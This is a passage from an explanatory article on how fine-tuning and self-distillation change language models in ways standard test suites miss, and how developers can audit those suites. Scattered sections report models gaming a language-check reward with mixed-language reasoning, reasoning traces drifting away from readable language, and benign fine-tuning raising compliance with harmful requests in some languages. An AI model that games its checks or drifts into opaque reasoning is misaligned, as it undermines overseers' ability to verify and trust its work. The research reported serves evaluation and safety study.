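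Their remedy also goes by the name of self-distillation, but it involves no generated text. They trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. As training continued on the full set, they added a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from the copy's:

loss = task loss + λ · KL(copy ‖ model)

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well as before, within 1.5 points. In a related experiment with 10,000 invented facts, penalizing changes to the weights did not help. Accuracy on the old facts still fell by about 10 points, the same as with ordinary training, unless the penalty was strong enough to interfere with learning.

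The invented facts also did more damage to old knowledge when they resembled it. After the researchers taught the model a million facts placing made-up cities with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", in particular countries, its accuracy on facts about real cities fell by 39 points. When the invented places had random identifiers instead of names, the loss never exceeded 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

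Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has an internal vector k and each answer a vector u. Learning that a new subject has answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject by roughly

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model gave each answer before the update. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are inside the model. It is large for Bergadena and Milan, and small for a random identifier and Milan. The middle factor connects this result to perplexity. If the model already gives the answer a probability close to 1, ū is almost equal to u_a and the whole product is close to zero. Familiar text does little damage according to this formula, whatever it is about.

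The loss also showed up without testing in another language. In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The two methods scored almost the same on a benchmark of everyday requests, with preference rates of 50.5% for ordinary training and 52.3% with the penalty. On facts the model had known before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points under ordinary training and by 1.7 points with the penalty. The knowledge questions in an ordinary English suite might have picked up some of this, but the result was clear only because the researchers had first checked what the model knew.

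### Refusing harmful requests in other languages

The studies so far mostly show losses that a developer can avoid, but in several multilingual studies, models ended up better than they were before training. These studies rely on a common lack of robustness, in which a model behaves well in English and much worse when given the same request in another language.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, measured this weakness with 315 harmful requests in ten languages. Llama 3 8B failed on 2.5% of them in English and 69.5% in Swahili. The researchers used self-distillation to close the gap. For example, the student receives a harmful request in Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives both the Bengali request and its English version, with an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. This method doesn't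 require anyone to write or buy answers. The researchers put the cost of generating answers for the competing methods at $450 to $1,200.

The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. When the student wrote the training text, Llama 3's average failure rate across all ten languages fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. It fell to 4.1% in Swahili and from 17.5% to 1.3% in Korean, although neither language was in the training data. An English test would have shown a change from eight failures to two, which a developer could dismiss as chance. In a second model, Qwen3 8B, English failures fell from 43 to 3. An English safety test would have shown that large improvement, but not how the improvement varied between languages.

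The study counted a reply as a failure if it was unsafe, incoherent or irrelevant. In Swahili, Qwen3 still failed on 63.8% of requests after one version of the training, but only 6.7% of its replies were unsafe. The other failures were incoherent or irrelevant. Both safety benchmarks in the study consist almost entirely of harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse more requests of every kind would score just as well. A developer should therefore test harmless requests in the same languages before calling the change an improvement.

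Training might transfer between languages because the model uses the same internal signal for refusal in all of them, though the evidence in this study does not favour that explanation. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations (the values it computes while processing text) that makes refusal more likely, and Qin and colleagues describe earlier work in which this direction carried over well between languages. If all languages share one signal, training that connects Bengali requests to it more reliably might also help with Swahili. But when the researchers tried PolyRefuse, a method that pushes activations along the shared direction without any training, average failures rose slightly, from 21.2% to 22.4% on Llama 3 and from 21.7% to 23.5% on Qwen3. The push may have been too weak or in the wrong place, so a shared signal could still explain why the training worked, but this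 remains a conjecture.

### Reasoning and writing in other languages

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, used a similar arrangement for mathematics in 17 African languages. The student receives a problem in Zulu, for example, while the teacher also receives the English problem and a worked English solution. The training set contained only 500 English problems, translated into the 17 languages. The researchers counted a test problem as solved if at least one of 12 attempts was correct. The average share of problems solved rose from 9.1% to 15.5% for Qwen3 1.7B, from 19.2% to 20.6% for the 4B version, and from 19.4% to 23.6% for the 8B version. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers changed these averages by no more than 0.2 points, probably because the models produced too few correct answers to learn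 from.

Some of this gain may be in how the model presents its answers, as with the missing answer lines in the Greek study. A script looked for each answer in a marked box, and accuracy during training rose and fell with the share of replies that used the box correctly (average correlations of 0.63 to 0.84, depending on the model). When Liu and colleagues raised the limit on reply length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the 8B model's advantage over its untrained version grew slightly, from 3.4 points to 4.1, so the gain did not come only from fitting replies within the limit.

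The method helped most where the model had been weakest. When the researchers trained the 4B model separately on eight languages and tested it on a harder benchmark, the medium-difficulty scores rose by 32.0 points in Swahili and 32.8 in Telugu, with smaller gains in Japanese, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. A developer who planned the training would know to look for these gains because they were its purpose, but someone who received the finished model and tested it only in English would miss them.

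*XL-Instruct* (Iyer, Rei and colleagues, 2025) studies requests in one language that ask for an answer in another, such as an English prompt that ends "Answer in German". The researchers built their training data from English web passages. A large Qwen model wrote a question that each passage could answer, then polished both. Translation models put the answer into the target language, and the researchers discarded the fifth of the examples with the lowest estimated translation quality. After fine-tuning on 8,000 of these examples, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4o mini's 21.5% of the time, up from 7.4%. An English test suite would have missed this gain, even though the prompts are in English, because it never asks for answers in another language. The paper also reports improvements in ordinary English writing, which would show up only in a suite that scores longer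 answers.

Here the text came from other models and from translation, so a model does not have to write its own training data to benefit. But translated answers can also do harm. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared fine-tuning on translated answers with preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had two models, EuroLLM 9B and aya 3B, write 64 answers to each prompt in each language. A scoring model trained on English preferences ranked the answers. Each pair consisted of the highest-scoring answer and one that scored about two standard deviations below the average.

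Fine-tuning on translated answers in all the languages together lowered EuroLLM's benchmark scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points, depending on the language. Preference tuning on the model's own answers changed them by −1.3 to +1.2 points. For aya, the first method lowered scores by 3.8 to 11.3 points and the second changed them by −0.5 to +0.6. The paper's text reports gains in 11 of 14 comparisons for aya, but its results show only seven, all small. On these benchmarks, preference tuning mainly avoided a loss. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods, because fine-tuning on translated answers used a learning rate forty times higher.

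Longer answers improved more clearly. One judge model preferred the tuned EuroLLM's replies to the original's 53.8% to 58.4% of the time across the seven languages, and the tuned aya's 55.5% to 66.3% of the time. A second judge also preferred the tuned EuroLLM in every language, but its preference for the tuned aya fell slightly below 50% in Danish and English. English benchmark scores rose by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, so an ordinary English suite would have shown no change worth reporting. Testing longer answers in English would have revealed a modest gain for EuroLLM, while the result for aya would have depended on the judge.

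### Conditions that favour a gain

The best-supported condition is that the model can already do the task with some help. The safety and reasoning methods depend on this, as does the tool-use training that Shenfeld and colleagues described. Where the help is not enough, the gain is smaller. Qwen3 could not write usable Swahili in most of its replies, and self-distillation did not change that. A developer can easily check this condition in advance by putting the extra information in the prompt and measuring how much the answers improve. If they do not improve, the model has little to learn from a copy of itself that has that information.

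The kind of help the teacher gets also matters, though the evidence comes from one study. When Qin and colleagues gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and the instruction to reason, Llama 3's failure rate fell only to 11.6%. Self-distillation also did serious harm in this case, cutting the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 18.6%.

There is also good evidence that a model keeps more of its old abilities when training changes its outputs only slightly. Wu and colleagues found this when they lowered the learning rate, and Kaplan and colleagues found it on three models when they penalised changes in the output probabilities. Neither technique requires generated data. A fair test of whether model-written answers are better would therefore compare them with human-written answers, using the best learning rate for each.

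There is moderate evidence that low perplexity predicts which data will do less damage. Three research groups found this pattern across several models, but the random-masking result shows that low perplexity does not fully explain it. Low perplexity also gives little indication of whether the model will improve at anything new.

The evidence that the model has to write the training text itself is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned EuroLLM on its own highest-scoring answers, its average score across the seven languages stayed the same, while training on aya's highest-scoring answers to the same prompts lowered it by 6.8 points. But aya also lost 7.4 points when it trained on its own answers, so those answers may have been poor training data for any model. In the safety study, text written by the student worked better than text written by the teacher on three of four models, by a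 wide margin on Llama 2 (2.5% failures against 8.9%). On the fourth model, it made almost no difference which of them wrote the text.

All of these results come from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Larger models have smaller performance gaps between English and other widely spoken languages, so this kind of training has less room to improve them in those languages. The potential gain is probably greater in languages with little text online, where even strong models still do worse and few developers run tests.

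## When the unseen change is a loss

A test suite that misses an improvement in Swahili will also miss a decline. Some declines are even harder to notice than gains because the score the developer is watching rises at the same time. One small model became much better at Ukrainian maths problems during training but had almost stopped using Ukrainian by the end.

### Reasoning that drifts into English

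The Ukrainian result comes from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on answers that a script can check. The researchers translated the GSM8K training problems into five languages and trained three small models on each translation, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In this method, the model writes several attempts at each problem, and a script gives each attempt a reward r, here 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. An attempt's advantage compares its reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

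Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Training can shift a model towards one language even though the reward does not depend on language. Suppose a model writes eight attempts at a Ukrainian problem. Six are in Ukrainian, of which two are correct, and two are in English, both correct. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the advantages sum to −2 for Ukrainian and +2 for English. The update therefore makes English more probable, and the next batch will probably contain more of it.

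The table shows accuracy on the translated test problems and the share of words in the target language, before and after training.

| Language | OLMo 2 1B: accuracy, % | OLMo 2 1B: words, % | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy, % | Llama 3.2 3B: words, % | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: accuracy, % | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: words, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 25.5 → 59.8 | 75.8 → 0.3 | 62.0 → 69.4 | 95.5 → 94.1 | 62.1 → 63.4 | 92.3 → 92.9 |
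| Japanese | 7.2 → 52.6 | 86.2 → 2.3 | 56.0 → 62.6 | 97.0 → 96.4 | 35.6 → 43.1 | 96.5 → 95.8 |
| Korean | 6.6 → 46.5 | 93.7 → 14.3 | 46.8 → 61.3 | 90.5 → 82.4 | 38.7 → 42.2 | 96.7 → 94.3 |
| Thai | 2.5 → 29.7 | 81.7 → 1.4 | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 |
| Ukrainian | 7.4 → 45.2 | 75.8 → 0.3 | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |

Accuracy rose in all fifteen cases. OLMo 2, trained mainly on English text, switched in every language. Llama lost Ukrainian but kept most of its Thai, while Qwen did the reverse, so a developer could not have predicted the switch from the language alone.

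Harder training problems can also trigger it. Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K. When the researchers added harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy on MATH500, a more difficult test, was 46.7% instead of 27.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on Korean translations of worked solutions to the same mix of problems kept about 95% of the words Korean, but reached 30.9% on MATH500.

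Whether the switch is a loss depends on the user. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on Chinese problems switched almost entirely to English, and the share of problems it solved in both Chinese and English rose from 46.4% to 79.7%. The change helps someone who needs only the numerical answer, but not a student who wants a worked solution in Chinese.

A language check that uses only easy test questions can also miss the problem. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, instructing it to reason and answer in the language of each question. On school-level problems in Bengali, 97.9% of its reasoning traces were in Bengali. On high-school and university-level problems, only 1.6% were in Bengali, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.9%, compared with 47.5% on the school-level problems).

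### What it costs to keep the language

One remedy is to also reward the model for answering in the right language. In the Ukrainian experiment, the researchers added half the share of Ukrainian words to each attempt's reward. Llama then kept 81.6% of its words in Ukrainian and reached 62.5% accuracy, 8.7 points above the untrained model, compared with a gain of 17.1 points from the original training. Discarding attempts that were mostly in English during training worked slightly better, with 88.0% Ukrainian and 63.8% accuracy. Sampling less varied attempts, without a language reward, gave 81.2% Ukrainian and 65.6% accuracy.

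*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests a smaller loss. The researchers trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters in eleven languages. They gave a bonus for reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompt, but only when the answer was correct. On the languages used in training, the models rewarded for English scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average than those rewarded for the prompt's language. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and it reached double digits for one small model on easy maths in some languages. These averages leave out the hardest cases, because the researchers rewarded a language only if the model already used it in at least 2.5% of its reasoning traces.

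The reward also had a side effect that a test in the training language would miss. When models trained to reason in one language were asked questions in other languages, they reasoned in the training language 51.0% of the time and in the user's language only 35.0%. Dobler and colleagues also found that some combinations of model and training language severely reduced performance in other languages on tasks outside the training set.

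Prompting a model to reason in a particular language can reduce its performance more than training it to do so. *LANG* (2026) reports that one prompting method raised the share of reasoning traces in the right language from 23.3% to 85.1% on a maths benchmark, with an 11.3% drop in accuracy. In *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, forcing a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points. After training, the model did so about 90% of the time without being forced, and scored 1.23 points above the original. That training also taught the model the task itself, so the higher score does not rule out a loss from the change of language.

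A model can also satisfy a language reward without reasoning in the target language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined a training method that combined a yes-or-no language check with a reward from a stronger judge model. The resulting traces often contained many Chinese and English words, with enough of the target language to pass the check. A developer who uses the same check for the reward and the final test will therefore overestimate how closely the model keeps to the target language.

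### Traces that become harder to follow

A trace can stay in one language and still become harder to read. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, a paper from October, call this language drift, and define it as the distance between a model's output and human language:

LD(π) = E [ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here π is the model, P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, and the average runs over prompts x. They prove that this distance has no upper limit under reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, because the reward doesn't depend on the wording of the trace. Under supervised fine-tuning the distance has a finite limit, because moving too far from the examples would raise the training loss. These results concern what can happen, so a particular fine-tuned model may still drift further than a particular model trained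 by reinforcement learning.

Sullivan and Koller trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, five times with each method. Other models then read part of each trace, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the readers guessed less accurately after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, so Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift appears when a task is new to the model. This fits the Korean result, but three small models and one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule.

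The paper also proves that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and the authors conclude that readable reasoning may have to be sacrificed for performance. The theorem is weaker than that conclusion because its measure of drift includes the final answers, and human answers are sometimes wrong. A model that reasoned exactly as people do but always gave the right answer would have infinite drift. The authors reply that on problems people cannot solve, such a model must be using the words in a new sense. That is a fair point about those problems, but it does not show that readable traces reduce accuracy on the rest, and the experiments do not test the theorem. The authors also say it is unclear whether mixing languages counts as drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too.

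### A language tag the model stops obeying

Like reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on another model's answers can remove control over the output language. One group of researchers fine-tuned models, usually a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, on ordinary questions with a tag that specified the language of the reply. Every tag in the training set specified English, and another model, typically GPT-4o mini, wrote the answers. Before training, the Qwen model followed the tag. Afterwards it answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish, although it kept more than 90% of its original MMLU score.

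The examples were correct English answers to requests for English, and the model that wrote them would have followed a Spanish tag. But if every tag specifies English, a model can fit the data just as well by always writing English as by using the tag. When the researchers varied the tag at random between English, French and German, the trained model still followed a Spanish tag. Varying it between English, British English and Scottish English did not help, presumably because writing English satisfies all three.

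This explanation is incomplete. When the researchers swapped the languages and trained only on Spanish tags, the model still obeyed English ones. They suspect this is because Qwen's original training data contained more English than Spanish, but they found no rule that predicted individual cases.

They later decided that MMLU was too easy a check because each answer is a single choice. Under a stricter rule, a trained model also had to keep more than 90% of its score on olympiad problems and on FollowBench, which tests instruction following. Their broad conclusions held, but compared with the other methods, self-distillation caused such changes more often than it had first seemed to, because it did less damage to other abilities. Good results on general benchmarks, even difficult ones, are therefore weak evidence that a model still obeys a particular instruction.

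The Qwen model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos first trained, on Greek traces alone, had lost its response to an instruction in the same way.

### Self-distillation that removes doubt

Self-distillation often protects a model's other abilities, but it can damage reasoning when the teacher's prompt gives away too much, such as a correct solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 100 difficult maths problems. Without a solution in the prompt, the model averaged 13,054 tokens per problem and 182.5 uses of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm". Adding a correct solution removed the need to question the approach, and the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 8.8 uses.

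The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other.

| Test | Before training, % | After training on unaided answers, % | After training on answers written with the solution in view, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79 | 51.04 | 20.21 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92 | 40.00 | 12.71 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.06 | 87.66 | 57.03 |
| MATH500 | 92.19 | 90.93 | 65.52 |

The same model wrote both datasets, and every answer was correct. Training on the damaging dataset made the model write as if it had already seen the solution. On-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes the text, did similar harm. Performance on AIME 2024 fell by roughly 40%, and a judge model counted 9.18 expressions of uncertainty per response, down from 21.36.

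Length might explain some of this, since the damaging answers were also about six times shorter. Kim and colleagues therefore ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on ten words that express doubt. The responses became shorter and performance fell, though less than under self-distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) adds evidence from five models, each fine-tuned on 800 of its own correct traces written without expressions of doubt. All five got worse on AIME 2024. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, went from solving 24 of the 30 problems (80.0%) to 13 (43.3%). Removing expressions of doubt is probably one cause of the decline, though neither experiment fully separates its effect from that of shorter responses.

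A fall of this size would show up in any suite with hard mathematics, but it might not show up in a test that resembles the training data. With 128 training problems or fewer, on-policy self-distillation quickly raised the score on those problems while responses became up to eight times shorter. The score on AIME 2024 fell, and it fell furthest with the fewest training problems. This may also explain why the method had worked well in chemistry, where the 2,400 questions belonged to six types and the test questions came from the same set. A developer who tests only on question types used in training will see only that answers became faster, shorter and more accurate.

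### Fewer different solutions

Average accuracy can also hide a loss of variety in a model's answers. Developers often let a model try a problem several times and keep an attempt that passes a check, which helps only if the attempts differ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares GRPO with self-distillation in which the teacher sees one of the student's own correct answers. The paper measures accuracy on a single attempt and the share of science questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

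| Model | GRPO: one attempt, % | GRPO: 16 attempts, % | Self-distillation: one attempt, % | Self-distillation: 16 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.9 | 83.6 | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 62.0 | 84.0 | 69.1 | 75.5 |

A developer who looked at single attempts would choose self-distillation for both models. Their explanation starts with two correct solutions, one of which is k times as probable as the other before training. An ideal reinforcement learner rewards both equally, so the ratio stays at k. Under self-distillation it becomes

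k · exp( (i₁ − i₂) / (1 + β) )

where i₁ and i₂ measure how much the example in the teacher's prompt raises the log-probability of each solution, on average, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. The example is usually a common kind of solution, and it makes similar solutions more probable. If k is 3, β is 0 and the example helps the common solution by 0.7 more than the rare one, the ratio rises to about 6. Repeated updates can then squeeze out the rare solution, although it is just as correct.

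The science questions are multiple choice, which makes the results for 16 attempts hard to interpret. A model guessing at random among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 16 tries, so some of GRPO's advantage may come from inconsistent guessing. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to find paths through a network with several valid routes, some short and some long. The self-distilled model did well on networks like those in training but solved none of a harder set that required less common routes. Showing the teacher more varied examples did not help. Every comparison is with GRPO, so the results do not show how much variety either method removed from the original model.

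Token entropy, a common shortcut, doesn't detect the problem either. It measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, and it was higher for the self-distilled models on the science questions, even though they solved fewer of them in 16 attempts.

### Harmless examples, uneven effects on safety

Fine-tuning on harmless text can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the size of the effect depends on the language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models on each version, then tested them with 440 harmful requests in English and in the training language. The table shows the share of requests that three of the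 models complied with before and after training.

| Model | Language of training | English requests, % | Requests in that language, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
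| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Llama trained on Hindi became less safe in English and apparently safer in Hindi. The larger Gemma 3 4B tended to change in the opposite direction. After training in other languages, it generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English, but the Portuguese version complied with four times as many in Portuguese as before. A team that ran only the English test could have reported an improvement. Scores on a short version of MMLU were not a consistent warning either, since they rose with compliance in some models and fell in others.

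Some of these changes are in ability rather than safety. Qwen3 0.6B also complied with fewer harmless requests after training, so it had probably become worse at answering anything. A model that understands Portuguese better may comply more often because it now understands the request. The training settings also matter. With a weaker form of the same training, Llama's compliance with Hindi requests rose slightly, to 25.3%, instead of falling. The study did not include human-written examples for comparison, so its results do not establish whether generated text caused these changes.

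### Warning signs in a dataset

The most common warning sign is a feature that never varies in the training data but will vary in use. For example, the language tag was always English, and the first Greek reasoning traces were always Greek. Variation helps only if it forces the model to use the feature, as three distinct languages did and three kinds of English did not. Before training, the phone company could list what its examples have in common, such as language, length and tone, and ask which a customer might want to change.

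Uniform data also produces gains. In the safety study by Qin and colleagues, training in four languages reduced failures in others, including Korean and Swahili. Dobler and colleagues found that English-only training raised scores on the practised tasks by 17 points or more in twelve other languages. Both useful and harmful habits learned from narrow data can spread, so a developer can use uniformity to decide what to test, but not to predict whether the result will be a gain or a loss.

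Another sign is a filter or reward that checks only the final answer. Such a check let through English reasoning in the Ukrainian experiment and overconfident reasoning in the self-distillation studies. STaR also uses such a filter, and its hints add a further risk because they produce reasoning written after the model has been given the answer.

That extra knowledge is itself a warning sign, although this is where the evidence conflicts most directly. Liu and colleagues gave their teacher a worked English solution and improved mathematics in African languages, while Kim and colleagues gave theirs a solution and made mathematics worse. The models' starting points may explain the difference. Liu's models solved few of the problems, so they had little ability to lose, whereas Kim's solved more than half of AIME 2024 by working slowly and checking its work. Nobody has tested this explanation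 directly. A developer can check for this problem by comparing the teacher's text with the model's unaided answers. Teacher text that is much shorter and expresses much less doubt is reason for suspicion.

The protections that worked for other abilities do not reliably prevent these losses. Training on text that is already probable under the model usually does less damage, but an average over a whole answer can hide a few words that matter. In the maths experiments, the difference between the informed teacher's predictions and the student's was up to 6.8 times as large for "Hmm" at the start of a sentence as for the average token. Lowering the learning rate prevented most of the forgetting that Wu and colleagues measured, but it only delayed the decline in mathematics. With the rate cut to a tenth, the model still ended up with the same style of reasoning.

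## Checking what an existing test suite can show

A developer who has read the training data will have a list of behaviours that fine-tuning may have changed. The existing test suite may be unable to measure some of them. The developer can find out which ones before running any model, using only the test items, the scoring script and some arithmetic.

### Auditing the inputs and the scoring

The audit starts with the inputs. The developer lists the ways real requests vary, such as language, spelling, tone or number of messages, and counts how many test items cover each variation. Documentation may list only the languages, so it helps to read a hundred items drawn at random. If every item is a single message, the scores don't measure what the model does in the tenth message of a conversation.

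A suite may also vary two things at once, such as language and task. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the language models inside voice agents, reports that one model scored more than 20 points lower in Tamil than in English, and a second model scored 30 points lower in Marathi. The paper does not attribute these gaps to language, because each language's items involve different agents and tasks. A suite supports a comparison between languages only if the same tasks appear in each.

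Next, the developer lists the properties of an answer that affect its score. Besides reading the script, the developer can take an answer that earned full marks, change one thing about it and score it again. For example, they might translate it from Spanish to English, make it three times as long, or put a false statement before the correct total. If the score stays the same, the suite cannot detect that change. The Greek researchers did much the same when they tested their reward against 28 kinds of cheating. This method is especially useful when a language model does the scoring, because the model's instructions don't fully determine how it scores answers.

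Test results can depend heavily on which property is measured. Developers usually rate speech recognition by word error rate, which counts every wrong word equally. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, Zhong and Bezzam (2026) report that Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had word error rates near 10% on 300 recordings of workplace speech. They also measured how often the transcripts preserved exact values that other software must act on, such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper scored 87.31% on this measure and Parakeet scored 78.81%.

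### How far the total can move

The last step is to calculate how much the total would change if a behaviour changed by a plausible amount:

change in total = w × Δb × c

Here w is the share of the total score from items where the behaviour can occur, Δb is the change in how often it occurs, and c is the credit that depends on it (1 for a full mark, 0 if the script ignores it).

Suppose 2% of a suite's items are not in English, and training raises the share of these answered in the correct language from 70% to 98%. If the scoring script marks wrong-language answers wrong, and the answers are otherwise correct, the total score rises by 0.02 × 28 = 0.56 points. In a suite of 1,000 items, this large improvement adds only five or six correct answers. If only 80% of the answers are otherwise correct, the total rises by about 0.45 points. If the script checks only the final answer, the total does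 not change.

These items can move the total by at most 2 points, even if the model goes from never using the right language to always using it. Reporting their score separately, using the stricter script, would show the 28-point rise without any new prompts, but a score based on twenty items is imprecise.

Many suites give each benchmark equal weight in the average, so w is a share of the score rather than of the questions. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, measured forgetting with an average of six benchmarks, where a 12-point fall on one benchmark lowers the average by 2 points.

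The table applies the calculation to the invented phone company's suite of 360 English and 40 Spanish questions. Every row assumes that nothing else changes, and the first row also assumes that the answers are otherwise correct.

| Possible change | Share of the suite, % | Effect if the script checks only the answer, points | Effect if it also checks the language, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish questions answered in Spanish: 70% → 98% | 10 | 0 | +2.8 |
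| Accuracy on Spanish billing questions: 90% → 60% | 3 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Accuracy on questions mixing Spanish and English: 80% → 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replies become twice as long | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An unchanged total from the company's current script is no evidence against three of these changes. It is only weak evidence against the drop on billing questions, because run-to-run noise could hide a 0.9-point change in the total.

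### Changed answers behind a steady average

Even when a suite covers the right inputs and properties, gains and losses can cancel out in the average. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured this in compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits, and usually compare benchmark accuracy before and after. Across six compression methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips.

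If G answers out of N go from wrong to right and L go from right to wrong, then:

change in accuracy = (G − L) / N

flip rate = (G + L) / N

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the phone company's model misses 12 Spanish questions it used to get right and gets right 12 English questions it used to miss. The total stays at 344 out of 400, or 86%, while accuracy in Spanish falls from 85% to 55%. The flip rate is 6%.

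When a model is merely disturbed, gains and losses balance because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. This offsets the fact that, on a question with four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. On MMLU questions, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's top two options averaged 0.758 when it answered correctly and 0.434 when it answered incorrectly, so a smaller disturbance could change a wrong answer. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

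If the model had 600 right answers out of 1,000, it would lose 30 of them, and about 53 of its 400 wrong answers would change. Changed wrong answers land on the right option more than a third of the time, because the remaining options are not equally likely. If half of the 53 did, the model would gain about 26 right answers. Accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

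Flips were more common on harder tasks. Two compression methods produced flip rates of 12% to 30% on GSM8K, compared with 2% to 4% on TriviaQA. The extra flips were a sign of real damage, since models with many of them also did significantly worse in open-ended conversations judged by GPT-4.

Later work explains how the flip rate depends on both the disturbance and the test. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) counts any change in the model's top choice as a flip, whether or not the choice was correct. If compression adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ to the score of each possible token, then for small σ:

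flip rate ≈ ρ(0) · σ / √π

The factor ρ(0) measures how common near ties are between the model's top two choices, so a benchmark on which the model is nearly always confident will show few flips. Doubling the noise doubles the flips. Random noise only approximates real compression. At the same overall divergence from the original model, it produced a median of 14% more flips than the compression methods did.

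Some flips are not caused by the change under study. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who counted the flips caused by restarting a model or by changing its batch size or the software that ran it. They treated only flips beyond that number as an effect of compression. A developer comparing a model before and after fine-tuning needs a similar baseline.

Flips are undesirable in compression, which is meant to leave behaviour unchanged, but some flips in fine-tuning are the intended improvement. The flip rate gives a developer a reason to look at individual answers, and sorting the flips by language or topic shows which users benefit and which are worse off. Flips still depend on the scoring script, so a change that the script ignores produces none.

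### Equal scores, different models

Two models can also agree on nearly every test answer and still behave differently on inputs outside the suite. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The paper compares this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has many solutions.

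The researchers trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models scored about the same on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one behaviour.

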